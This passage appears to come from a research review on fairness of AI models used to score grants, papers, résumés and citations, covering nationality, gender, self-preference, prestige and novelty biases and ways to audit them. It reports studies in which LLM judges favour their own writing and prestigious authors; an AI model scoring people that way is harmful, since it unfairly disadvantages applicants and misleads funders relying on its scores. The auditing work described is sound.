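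| Model | Chose the person from the Global South |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% |

The three large models mostly responded to income. They chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda almost every time, but GPT-4o chose people from rich Gulf states in only about a quarter to a third of comparisons. When both countries had the same income, the large models had little or no preference for the Global South. The two small models favoured the Global North regardless of income.

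Academic status also affected whom the models chose. When four people from the same country made a request, GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions, while Claude preferred tenured professors if the request was for a CV.

Human professors seem to have the opposite preference from the large models. In an earlier experiment with real emails, which inspired this one, people with Nigerian or Pakistani names were less likely than people with German names to receive a paywalled article. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared because the professors answered one email at a time. When AlDahoul and colleagues tried single requests in a pilot, every model approved every request. An audit based only on single requests would therefore have missed the preference that appeared when two people competed.

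The small models may have absorbed a geographic skew from their training data, and safety training may have pushed the large ones the other way. AlDahoul and colleagues treat both as hypotheses, since the models differ in size as well as training. A funder that wants to favour applicants from poor countries should do so through an explicit rule about need, because a country's income does not change how much someone contributed.

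### Gender and ethnicity in AI reference lists

Some audits have found little of the bias one would expect a model to learn from academic writing. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model GLM to name 50 important scholars in each of four areas of AI, then compared the answers with lists of leading scholars. They found no evidence that the models over-recommended men, white scholars or scholars from developed countries.

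This result is weaker than it sounds because Tian and colleagues built the comparison lists from citation counts and manual screening, so a model that reproduced the existing inequalities would have passed. They also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false. The best model's lists of important papers had only 20% precision, which leaves few correct answers to examine.

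*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) isolated the effect of gender by changing only the authors' names. The study replaced the names in the reference lists of 660 articles from 22 fields with clearly male or female pseudonyms, then had four models choose the most relevant references. When men and women were equally represented, no model had a detectable gender bias. When they were not, GPT-4o favoured papers with male names, while GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku had no consistent gender preference.

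The models also tended to favour the majority. When men outnumbered women in lists of at least 30 papers, every model except GPT-4o-mini chose the men's papers more often than expected from their share of the list. A model with no general preference for men could therefore disadvantage women in a field where most authors are men, and an audit that used only balanced lists would not detect this bias.

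### Preference for AI writing

Many contributors now use an LLM to describe their work, and the same model may score it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) gives a common explanation for why this could raise their scores. LLM judges tend to give higher marks to text that is predictable to them, and a model's own writing is highly predictable to it.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang tested this on 2,245 human-written résumés from before LLMs were widespread. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one for the same candidate.

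Xu and colleagues define bias as the percentage of times a model chose its own summary minus the percentage of times it chose the other. GPT-4o's bias was 98%. After they adjusted for length, tone, vocabulary and other signs of quality, it was still 82%, equivalent to choosing its own summary 91% of the time. The larger models' adjusted bias ranged from 67% to 82%. Two of the smallest models scored about 12% and −1%. When human annotators had preferred the human summary, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still consistently chose their own.

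Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations. In each simulation, five human-written résumés and the evaluator's rewrites of them competed for four interviews. Candidates who had used the evaluator's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in sales and accounting. These figures appear to be percentage-point gaps, in which case the relative difference in the two groups' chances was even larger.

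But most of this was not a preference for the model's own writing over other AI writing:

| Evaluator | Adjusted bias against human summaries | Adjusted bias against other models' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 5% (Llama), −18% (DeepSeek) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 2% (GPT-4o), −3% (DeepSeek) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 12% (GPT-4o), 16% (Llama) |

Using any good LLM might therefore bring most of the advantage. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because the adjustment covers only the features that software can count, and King and Worthington's former editors also usually preferred the AI's writing.

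Telling the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama's from 79% to 30%. A majority vote among GPT-4o and two very small models cut GPT-4o's 82% to 30%, but even replacing the two small models with coin tosses would have cut it to 41%, because random votes weaken every preference, including a justified one.

### Are stronger models fairer?

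Tech Times also reports that making a model smarter may make it a more biased judge. The claim comes from *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), but the paper's data support a weaker conclusion.

Yang and colleagues had 20 models answer the same 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the answers out of 10, and two answers counted as equally good if their marks differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then chose between its own answers and equally good ones from other models, seeing every pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured a model's bias as the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times, minus the share in which it chose the other model's answer both times.

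LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, compared with a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had almost no bias.

Bias had no clear relation to the quality of a model's own answers. Thirteen models were good at recognising much better answers. Six of these favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four favoured others by more than 8, and three had a bias of 8 points or less. The average size of the bias, in either direction, was 13.5 points for these thirteen and 8.4 for the seven weaker judges. But some of the weaker judges seem to have chosen answers mostly by position. A judge that always picks the first answer gets a bias of zero on this test,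 which makes weak judges look fairer than they are.

Other studies disagree about whether self-preference grows with model size. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less of it in larger models, while Xu and colleagues found more. Xu and colleagues' main comparison was with human writing, so their result could reflect larger models' stronger preference for polished AI prose in general. A funder would do better to test the particular model than to assume that a newer one is fairer.

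Much of the older evidence that models favour their own answers may also reflect poor judgement. A model that got a question wrong may not recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compared how often a judge chose its own wrong answer with how often it chose a similar model's wrong answer. According to the paper's ICML abstract, only 51% of the earlier examples held up under this comparison.

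Labels can create a bias that the text alone does not. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when judges were not told who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding which tool an applicant used is an easy precaution, although it would not remove a preference for AI prose.

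### How to separate bias from quality

Researchers can test well for nationality and gender bias by swapping the label while keeping the text fixed. This doesn't work for writing style, because changing the style can make a description clearer. To test whether models favor their own writing, researchers can have two models judge the same pairs of texts, with each model having written one text in every pair. If both models prefer the same text, it may be better, but if each prefers its own, quality cannot explain both choices.

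Xu and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this test. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's by 18, so the two largely agreed. Averaged across each pair, the models' preference for their own summaries was −3 points for DeepSeek and GPT-4o, 3 for GPT-4o and Llama, and 6 for DeepSeek and Llama. These are all far smaller than the 72% to 82% bias against human summaries. To find out how much of that larger gap is a mistake, experts would have to judge the candidates without seeing either summary.

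The same idea works for comparing groups of contributors:

bias = gap in AI scores − gap in blind experts' scores

If the AI gives one group an average score of 7.2 and another 6.2, while experts who cannot see who did the work give them 6.8 and 6.3, then a difference in quality, as the experts judge it, explains only half of the AI's one-point gap. Running the existing human process on the same contributions would provide a second comparison, and might show that its gap is larger than the AI's. If the experts share the AI's prejudice, for instance against imperfect English, comparing their scores with the AI's will not reveal it, but evidence of what the work later achieved would help.

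None of these tests can prove that the training data caused the bias. To test that, a developer could choose several hundred little-known projects and train one copy of a model further on pages about a random half of them. A second copy would be trained on the same amount of text about unrelated subjects. Both copies would then score all the projects from identical submissions. If the first copy gave the projects covered in its training higher scores, relative to the rest, than the second copy did, coverage alone would be raising scores. If instead its scores for those projects were closer to the experts' judgements, with good projects rising and poor ones falling, the extra training would have made it a better judge of them.

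## Does it favour people who are already well known?

An evaluator can favour well-known people in two ways. It may give more credit for the same work when it sees an authority signal, such as a famous name or a prestigious journal. Or it may judge fairly whatever it reads, but find far more about the well-known person. Hiding names can prevent the first problem, but it doesn't help when nobody recorded what a lesser-known person did.

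### Swapping the records of two papers

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested how models react to authority signals when they recommend papers. They wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics and gave eight models ten papers to choose from for each question. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, plus its authors' names, affiliations and h-indices. (An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

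The models then answered the same questions with the same titles and abstracts but different authority signals. In one version, high-prestige and low-prestige papers swapped these signals. In another, middling papers received elite venues and affiliations, authors with h-indices of 50 to 80, and three to five times as many citations.

| Model | Recommendations changed by swapping | Changed by inflating |
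|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% |
| All eight | 39.2% | 21.7% |

These figures combine three sets of instructions, two of which told the models to ignore prestige. With neutral instructions, swapping changed 44.2% of recommendations.

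Not every change favoured prestige. When Jinadu and colleagues inflated some records, 68.2% of the changed recommendations went to a paper with higher authority, compared with only 40.9% when they swapped records. They attribute the lower figure to the swap scattering prestige across the list. Some changes were probably random, since the models ran at their default settings and they don't report how often the models changed their answers when the prompt stayed the same.

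Random variation can't explain the change in which papers were recommended, though. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations when they had their real records. After the records were swapped, they received 32.5%, while the share going to the least prestigious papers rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. As a rough guess, the top papers would have received about 42%, the midpoint of 52.1% and 32.5%, if records had no effect. That is 12 points above their 30% share of the candidates and 10 points below what they received with their real records, so about half of their lead came from their abstracts and half from their records.

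Inflating a record had a much smaller effect. The middling papers' share of recommendations rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the papers with inflated records slightly less often than chance.

To find out which signals mattered most, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot in which three small open-weight models chose among ten copies of one title and abstract, each with a different record. They calculated these relative weights:

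| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 35% |
| Median h-index of the authors | 29% |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 19% |
| Citations | 14% |
| Affiliation | 3% |

The five signals together explained only a small part of the models' choices, and the frontier models may weigh them differently.

### Reviewers that see a university

The near-zero weight for affiliation is surprising, because audits of AI peer review have found that affiliation affects ratings. In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues gave nine models 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Each paper had one invented author from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. All nine models gave the higher rating to the author from the higher-ranked university more often than to the author from the lower-ranked one.

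Most ratings were the same for both universities. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap. Among papers that ICLR had rejected, it favoured the stronger university in 26.9% of comparisons and the weaker one in 7.6%, and gave equal ratings in the rest. Llama 3.1 70B gave equal ratings at least 95% of the time.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated an expected rating for seven of the models, which is the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Ministral 8B's printed ratings of accepted papers were tied in 94% of comparisons, but its expected ratings favoured the stronger university in 68.6% and the weaker one in 26.6%. The researchers interpret this as a bias that later training masked. The percentages count even a difference of 0.01 as a win, so they measure how often the expected ratings differed, but not by how much. A funder who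 averages many runs of one model gets something close to an expected rating, and could bring these small differences back into the scores.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in one model, GPT-4o-mini. They attached 40 invented names and four universities to ten papers published in the journal *PNAS* and collected 402,500 responses. Replacing Harvard or Stanford with a little-known public university nearby lowered the model's quality scores by 1.0% when it acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. The share of reviews recommending rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but that result was only just statistically significant. Women also fared worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 1.6 percentage points in rejection recommendations.

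A leading journal had already accepted these papers, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline submissions. *Justice in Judgment* gives some idea of how much. When the model QwQ-32B reviewed papers that ICLR had rejected, it accepted 21.4% of them when they were attributed to a strong university and 17.5% when they were attributed to a weak one.

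The results on affiliation are compatible because the models had different information. Jinadu and colleagues showed the venue, citations and h-indices beside each affiliation, then estimated the effect of affiliation after accounting for those other signals. In the peer-review audits, the university was almost the only clue to the author's standing, so it could serve as a proxy for the other signals. The audits also compared universities at opposite ends of the rankings. Affiliation therefore probably matters most for applicants who have little else on their record, including students and people applying for their first grant.

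### Seniority and fame

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found larger effects when they changed the author's seniority or publication record. Several models rated the same accepted paper higher for a senior researcher than for an undergraduate in over 25% of comparisons, and they rarely did the reverse. Every model favoured an author with 100 publications at top venues over an author with none in at least 20% of comparisons, and some did so in over 40%.

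Newer models also respond to fame. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, rate 600 ICLR 2026 submissions with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale when the author was described as a well-known researcher with over 100,000 citations rather than a less established one. Claude Opus 5's ratings were 0.5 points higher. Few real applicants differ this much, so the usual advantage should be smaller.

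Zhao and colleagues compared this with human reviewers at the same conference. Reviewers gave higher ratings to papers from more reputable institutions even when they probably could not identify the authors, perhaps because those authors wrote better papers. The rise was steeper when a preprint was already online, by about 0.06 to 0.19 points across the whole range of reputations. That is less than the effect on most of the models, but the models were given a description of the author's fame, whereas many human reviewers may never have looked for the preprint.

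In the human reviews, reputation was most strongly linked to whether a paper reached a rating of around 3.5 to 4.5, close to the acceptance borderline. It made little difference to papers that were clearly good or bad. Reputation could therefore have almost no effect on a conference's average ratings but still give famous authors a noticeable number of the last available places.

*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) tested four older models on abstracts accompanied by invented CVs or the names of famous researchers. Weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or famous names raised them. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was the least affected overall, possibly because it contained less information about authors and institutions. Jinadu and colleagues found the opposite, with small models the most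 affected, so model size is a poor guide to how easily a model is swayed.

Sajeva and Merialdo's detailed results probably overstate the effects. Many abstracts already had top marks, so the researchers looked for gains among the lowest-scoring tenth and for losses among the highest-scoring tenth. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the average after any change to the prompt, even an irrelevant one. Adding a neutral CV to the same abstracts would have shown how much of the movement had nothing to do with prestige.

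### Which experts do models name?

Some evaluators also have to decide whom to consider. In GG24, for example, a model chose which projects the jurors would compare. A model that chooses from memory leaves out people it cannot recall, and it recalls much-cited papers far better than others.

In *Whose Name Comes Up?* (2025), Barolo, Valentin and colleagues asked six open-weight models to name physicists, three times a day for a month, and checked the answers against the American Physical Society's publication records. The models favoured senior, productive and highly cited researchers. Physicists based in the United States made up 30% of those in the records but over half of the recommendations in every task. Gemma 2 9B included Nobel laureates in about half of its recommendations.

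Some prompts asked for the most influential physicists, who would have many citations anyway, so the requests for early-career physicists are better evidence of a problem. Llama 3 8B matched the requested career stage most often, but only in just over half of its suggestions. Most models were better at naming senior researchers than early-career ones.

Newer models and web search have not solved this. A follow-up by Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested 22 models. When two Gemini models used web search, the names they gave were at least as accurate as before, but their lists were less diverse in gender and ethnicity. Asking for a balanced list increased diversity, but the models then named more people who did not appear in the physics records. Making the models' output more random changed the names but did not broaden the range of people.

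The location a user gives also affects the model's list. In the third study of the series, Sanchez-Guzman, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) found that prompts mentioning South Africa produced less accurate lists, while prompts mentioning Japan produced accurate lists dominated by very productive scholars. A funder can avoid most of these problems by taking candidates from applications or a complete register and using the model only to score them.

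### Work that leaves no record

Even a full list of candidates may leave out some of what each person did. There is little direct evidence on how AI evaluators treat maintenance, mentoring or reviewing, because most experiments start from a written paper or a public list of publications.

The closest evidence is about gaps in research databases. Zhao and colleagues tried to find ICLR authors in OpenAlex, a public index of research, using ORCIDs, which are identifiers that researchers can register for. Only 44.4% of 49,246 authors had listed one, and many of those identifiers led to no record. The records were more complete for established researchers. All these people had just submitted a paper to a major conference, so someone who mainly fixes bugs or advises students would probably be even harder to find.

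Some of the missing work is invisible by design. Conferences keep reviewers' names secret, so an evaluator cannot tell from public pages who wrote the reviews. Mentoring mostly shows up in someone else's achievements. Maintenance leaves a record of code changes, but not of the failures those changes prevented.

Suppose two people each did work worth 10 points, but public records cover 8 points of the first person's work and 3 points of the second's. An evaluator that scores those records perfectly will give the first person $7,273 of a $10,000 pool and the second $2,727, even if it can't see their names.

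The funder needs better evidence in this case. Conferences could confirm who reviewed for them, and users of a project could name the people whose help they relied on. The evaluator should report where it lacks evidence, so that the funder doesn't mistake an empty record for a worthless contribution. Colleagues can exaggerate to help their friends, so the funder would have to check some of their statements.

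A funder could estimate how much gaps in public records affect scores by scoring a sample of people twice, once from public records alone and once with confirmed private evidence added. If scores rose more for less visible people than for well-known people, the missing records had been putting less visible people at a disadvantage.

### How a small advantage grows

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect" to describe how scientists who are already recognised receive a disproportionate share of the credit. AlDahoul and colleagues cite later research showing that early success in winning funding can lead to further resources, regardless of merit. In a 2025 experiment, models generating reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues, which would give those papers still more citations.

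An invented illustration shows how this could happen with an AI evaluator. Two contributors do equally good work, but one starts with 60% of the visibility and the other with 40%. Each round, the evaluator divides credit in proportion to visibility raised to a power *k*, and each person's share of the credit becomes their visibility in the next round. If the first person's share is *s*, their next share is

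*s*ᵏ / (*s*ᵏ + (1 − *s*)ᵏ)

The table gives the share of the person who started with 60%.

| Round | *k* = 1.2 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 62% | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 64% | 60% | 56% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| 10 | 92% | 60% | 51% |

With a power of 1.2, the first round shifts only two percentage points of credit to the better-known person, which someone auditing a single round could easily dismiss. After ten rounds, that person receives over 90% of the credit. The gap closes if the power is below 1 and stays the same if it is exactly 1.

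The illustration is harsh because visibility depends entirely on past credit. If only a fraction *f* of visibility comes from past credit and the rest comes from new work, that remaining part is equal for these two people. The gap then closes over time if *k* × *f* is below 1. With a power *k* of 1.2, the gap closes as long as past credit supplies less than about 83% of visibility.

Nobody knows what power would describe a real evaluator, and the power would also depend on the payment rule. Paying only the top few would strengthen the effect. A funder could weaken it by keeping earlier awards and scores out of the next round's evidence, and could check for it by tracking whether people with equally good blind scores get increasingly different results over several rounds.

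### Hiding the names

Blinding, which means removing clues to who did the work, should be easier with an AI than with a person. Howell and colleagues point out that a model has only the text it is given, so a funder can check what has been removed. This advantage disappears if the model can search the web and find the same paper with its authors' names on it.

A model may also recognise the work. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers Howell and colleagues used, without internet access and even though the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. The titles and authors had already appeared in preprints and news coverage. The model could no longer identify the authors after Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts.

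*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models can also make good guesses about who wrote a text. Given a short list of possible authors, the models' first choice was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. A real evaluator would rarely have such a list, and a correct guess does not necessarily affect a score. To find out whether it does, a funder could have a model score anonymous papers and then, in a separate conversation, guess who wrote them. If papers that it attributed to famous people scored higher than blind experts thought they should, the hidden names would still be affecting the scores.

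Either everyone in a round should be anonymous or nobody should. In Howell and colleagues' experiment, the reviewer recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points less often with any invented author than with no author. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four documents. A file labelled with an ordinary first name tended to score slightly higher than the same file without one. A round that mixed named and anonymous submissions could therefore put the anonymous ones at a disadvantage.

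A funder should look beyond averages, because an evaluator could appear fair on average and still treat particular applicants differently because of their names. In Popov's results, Gemini 4 Argon scored documents labelled "Chen" only 0.05 points lower on average than those labelled "Sergey", but the name Chen raised one document's score by 0.24 points and lowered another's by 0.35.

A funder that has to keep an open-source contributor's name can still remove their employers, awards, follower counts and list of previous grants. For papers, Jinadu and colleagues' weights suggest that removing the venue and the authors' h-indices matters more than removing the affiliation.

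### Telling the model to ignore prestige

A simpler remedy is to tell the evaluator to judge only the work. Jinadu and colleagues tried giving the models a mild instruction to ignore fame, institutional prestige, h-indices and citation counts. They also tried a stronger one, to ignore venues as well and judge solely from the abstract.

| Instruction | Explanations mentioning authority | Recommendations changed by swapping |
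|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction reduced mentions of authority by about three-quarters but reduced the number of changed recommendations by less than a third. Someone who checked only the models' explanations would think the instruction had worked much better than it did. The gap between the two effects may be somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because some recommendations changed at random, and no instruction about prestige would prevent that.

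Swapping changed more of the frontier models' recommendations under the mild instruction than under the neutral one. The rate rose from 21.2% to 26.0% for GPT-5.4, from 27.6% to 32.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26.4% to 28.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. No single model's increase was statistically significant, but the combined increase of 3.9 percentage points was. The mild instruction did not mention venue, the signal with the most weight in the pilot, so the models may have relied more on venue when told to ignore the other signals. Jinadu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

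The strong instruction reduced the effect of swapping in all eight models. However, neither instruction much reduced the effect of inflated records, which changed 21.8% of recommendations with neutral instructions and 21.0% with strong ones. Removing the signals is safer than asking a model to ignore them. A funder that has to leave them in can check whether its instructions help by repeating the swap test with the exact wording it plans to use.

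### When reputation is useful evidence

One argument for considering reputation is that a short report may not show whether someone ran an experiment carefully, and a researcher whose earlier results have held up is probably more reliable than a stranger.

The correction for luck described earlier, using each person's own average, shows how much reputation should matter. Suppose an established contributor's work averages 7, a newcomer's averages 5, and each submits something that looks like a 6. If half of the variation in apparent quality is error, the best estimates are 6.5 and 5.5. If better evidence reduces the error to a fifth of the variation, they become 6.2 and 5.8. The advantage of a good reputation should therefore shrink from 1 point to 0.4 as the evidence improves.

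This argument works only if the reputation reflects the quality of earlier work. Fame that came from a prestigious employer, or from an earlier evaluator's favouritism, would add the same error again. The argument is also stronger for hiring, where the employer wants to predict future work, than for rewarding finished work. Even when the estimates are right on average, a newcomer who produced work worth a 6 gets less than an established person whose work was equally good, and may then find it harder to build a reputation.

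Howell and colleagues reject this defence for their own experiment because they assigned the universities at random, so affiliation carried no information about the papers. But the model had no way to detect that the affiliations were random, and outside the experiment, a university's name might help indicate whether a laboratory can do the work it describes. Their audit shows that prestige changed the scores, but not how much weight prestige would deserve with real applicants.

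A funder could measure that weight by scoring several hundred contributions without any authority signals, then waiting until experts who did not know the contributors could judge what the work had achieved. If reputation helped predict the experts' judgements among contributions with the same blind score, it would deserve some weight. If showing names to the AI gave established contributors a larger advantage than those judgements justified, the excess would be favouritism.

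## Does it mark down unconventional research?

An evaluator that never sees names could still be unfair to people whose work looks unlike anyone else's. This is harder to test than favouritism towards famous people, because researchers can swap the names on a paper but cannot change how original it is without also changing other things about it.

### What counts as unconventional

Topic novelty is how different a paper's subject is from the subjects of other papers. Researchers usually have a program turn each abstract into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that abstracts about similar things get similar numbers. They then measure the distance from each abstract to its nearest neighbour. A strange approach to a popular problem gets a low score. If two teams independently submit the same radical idea to one conference, both papers get low scores because their abstracts are close together.

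Other researchers look for rare combinations, such as two cited journals or two subject keywords that had never appeared together in an earlier paper. This method detects ideas borrowed from a distant field but misses new ideas that stay within one field, and a stray reference can raise a paper's score.

Disruption depends on what happens after publication. Let *a* be the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both, and *c* the number that cite only its references. The disruption index is

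(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

The disruption index measures whether later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it references, and it runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both the paper and its references, and 120 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. A high value suggests that the paper replaced earlier work instead of adding to it. The index takes years to settle, so an evaluator can't use it to score new work. It also depends on citing habits, since later papers are more likely to cite something from a long reference list, which lowers the index.

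None of these measures shows whether the work is good. A nonsensical paper can be extremely novel, so a low score for an unconventional paper is a mistake only if the paper deserved a higher one.

### Why training could hurt or help

Two tendencies described earlier, favoring predictable text and filling gaps in knowledge with what is typical, would lower the scores of excellent but unfamiliar work. Much of what a model learns about research also comes from published papers, so if reviewers rejected unusual work, the model was trained on less of it.

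A reviewer has to know what already exists to recognise a new idea, and developers train models on far more papers than anyone could read. A human reviewer may call a method original because they don't know it is standard in a neighbouring field, or dismiss one because they don't understand the field it came from. A model trained on papers from both fields could avoid both mistakes.

### The pairwise ranking of ICLR papers

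The most direct evidence of a preference for conventional work comes from the pairwise ranking by Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini read the title, abstract, captions and main text of two submissions, wrote two sentences about each and chose one. Zhang and colleagues prompted it to be very critical and to consider novelty, among other things. They then "accepted" the top papers in the resulting ranking, taking as many as the conference had accepted.

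Papers accepted under the ranking averaged 20 citations, slightly more than the 19.4 for the papers ICLR 2024 accepted. A random selection would have averaged 8.6. The ranking's result is more impressive because acceptance by the conference brings a paper attention, and therefore citations.

The ranking accepted 41% of the papers that the conference had accepted. Zhang and colleagues consider this roughly comparable to NeurIPS 2021, where a second committee accepted 48% of the first committee's choices. But the ranking accepted 31% of all submissions, so random selection would have matched 31% of the conference's choices, compared with about 22% at NeurIPS. The ranking therefore did 10 percentage points better than chance, while the second NeurIPS committee did 26 points better. The ranking also rejected 41 of the 86 papers that ICLR had chosen for talks.

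Zhang and colleagues then measured topic novelty as the distance from each abstract to its nearest neighbour at the same conference. At every conference they examined, the model's top papers were closer to their neighbours than the human reviewers' top papers were. The model's top papers also came from a smaller set of prestigious institutions. At ICLR 2023, ten institutions supplied 43.8% of the model's top papers and 27.0% of the reviewers', although the prompt had no field for names or affiliations. In 2024 the figures were 37.2% and 26.7%.

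The novelty gap may partly come from the mix of fields. The model accepted 56% of robotics papers and 12% of learning-theory papers, while human reviewers accepted 32% and 50%. If abstracts in the fields it accepted most often resemble each other more, its choices would look less novel even if it didn't favour familiar ideas within a field. Zhang and colleagues built a second version of the ranking that matched the reviewers' mix of fields, but they measured novelty on the first. They also suggest that the low marks for theory could reflect weak mathematical reasoning, which is much less of a problem for current models.

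The citation result does not settle whether the model was right to prefer these papers, because novel work often takes longer to gather citations. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) measured a paper's novelty by the new combinations of journals it cited. Highly novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited in their first few years, but more likely in the long run. Zhang and colleagues' study appeared in 2025, so the ICLR 2024 papers had had little time to gather citations. An evaluator could succeed at picking papers that are cited early partly by avoiding the most novel work.

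### Do AI reviewers notice originality?

*Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared what AI and human reviewers write about. Eight models reviewed about 680 papers that ICLR had rejected between 2021 and 2024. A program labelled each strength and weakness the models raised by topic, such as novelty, clarity or validity, and compared these labels with the labels for the points behind the conference's decision. It scored agreement from 0 to 1, counting both missed points and extra ones against the model.

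DeepSeek-R1's agreement with the experts was 0.95 on criticisms of validity and 0.66 on praise for novelty, but only 0.12 on criticisms of a lack of novelty. Llama 405B's agreement on criticisms of a lack of novelty was 0.01.

King and Worthington cite this study to support the worry that AI fails to recognise or reward novelty. The study found a slightly different problem: the models readily praised novelty but seldom faulted a paper for lacking it. This can still hurt original work. Suppose two equally sound contributions split $10,000 in proportion to their scores, and experts would give the original one a 7 and the derivative one a 5. If the model gives both a 7, the original one's share falls from $5,833 to $5,000.

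That study used old models and covered only rejected papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often do criticise a lack of novelty in the method. The OpenAI and Anthropic models still rated the papers chosen for talks lower than human reviewers did. All three models used a narrow part of the scale, which would limit the score of any outstanding paper, whether or not it was original.

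Models may also rely heavily on authors to point out what is new. *NovBench* (2026) found that GPT-4o could identify the main innovation a paper claimed, but exaggerated the contribution and often missed other innovations when there were several.

*InsightPro* (2026) provides the best evidence in the models' favour. Three experts and several LLM judges scored 72 research ideas on six qualities, including novelty. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness. A much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached a correlation of 0.43. But GPT-6 Astra had generated the ideas, so probably few of them were strange to it.

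There is less evidence on disruption. In *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers*, Tian, Liu and Bu (2024) asked ChatGPT, Claude and GLM for important papers in four areas of AI. The recommended papers were less disruptive on average than the fields' real classics. They were also newer, and newer papers tend to have longer reference lists, which could explain some of the gap. Over 40% of the recommendations were false. The paper also reports that most of the disruption scores were above 1, the index's maximum, so its figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

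### Eleven models with one taste

A funder might hope that if one model undervalues a contribution, another will score it higher. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much models differ in which papers they choose to cite.

The study tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic using 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure papers and classics. Each of 120 prompts presented 30 of these papers, picked at random, and asked for a short review or position piece that cited at most ten. The prompts included the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors and random years, and left out venues and citation counts.

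Some papers will be cited more than others by luck, so Alemohammad and colleagues compared each model with random choices from the same lists. Under random choice, the most-cited tenth of the papers received 15.6% of citations. When the models chose, the top tenth received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each paper appeared in about 30 prompts, yet each model never cited some of them, with the number ranging from 2 to 20 across models.

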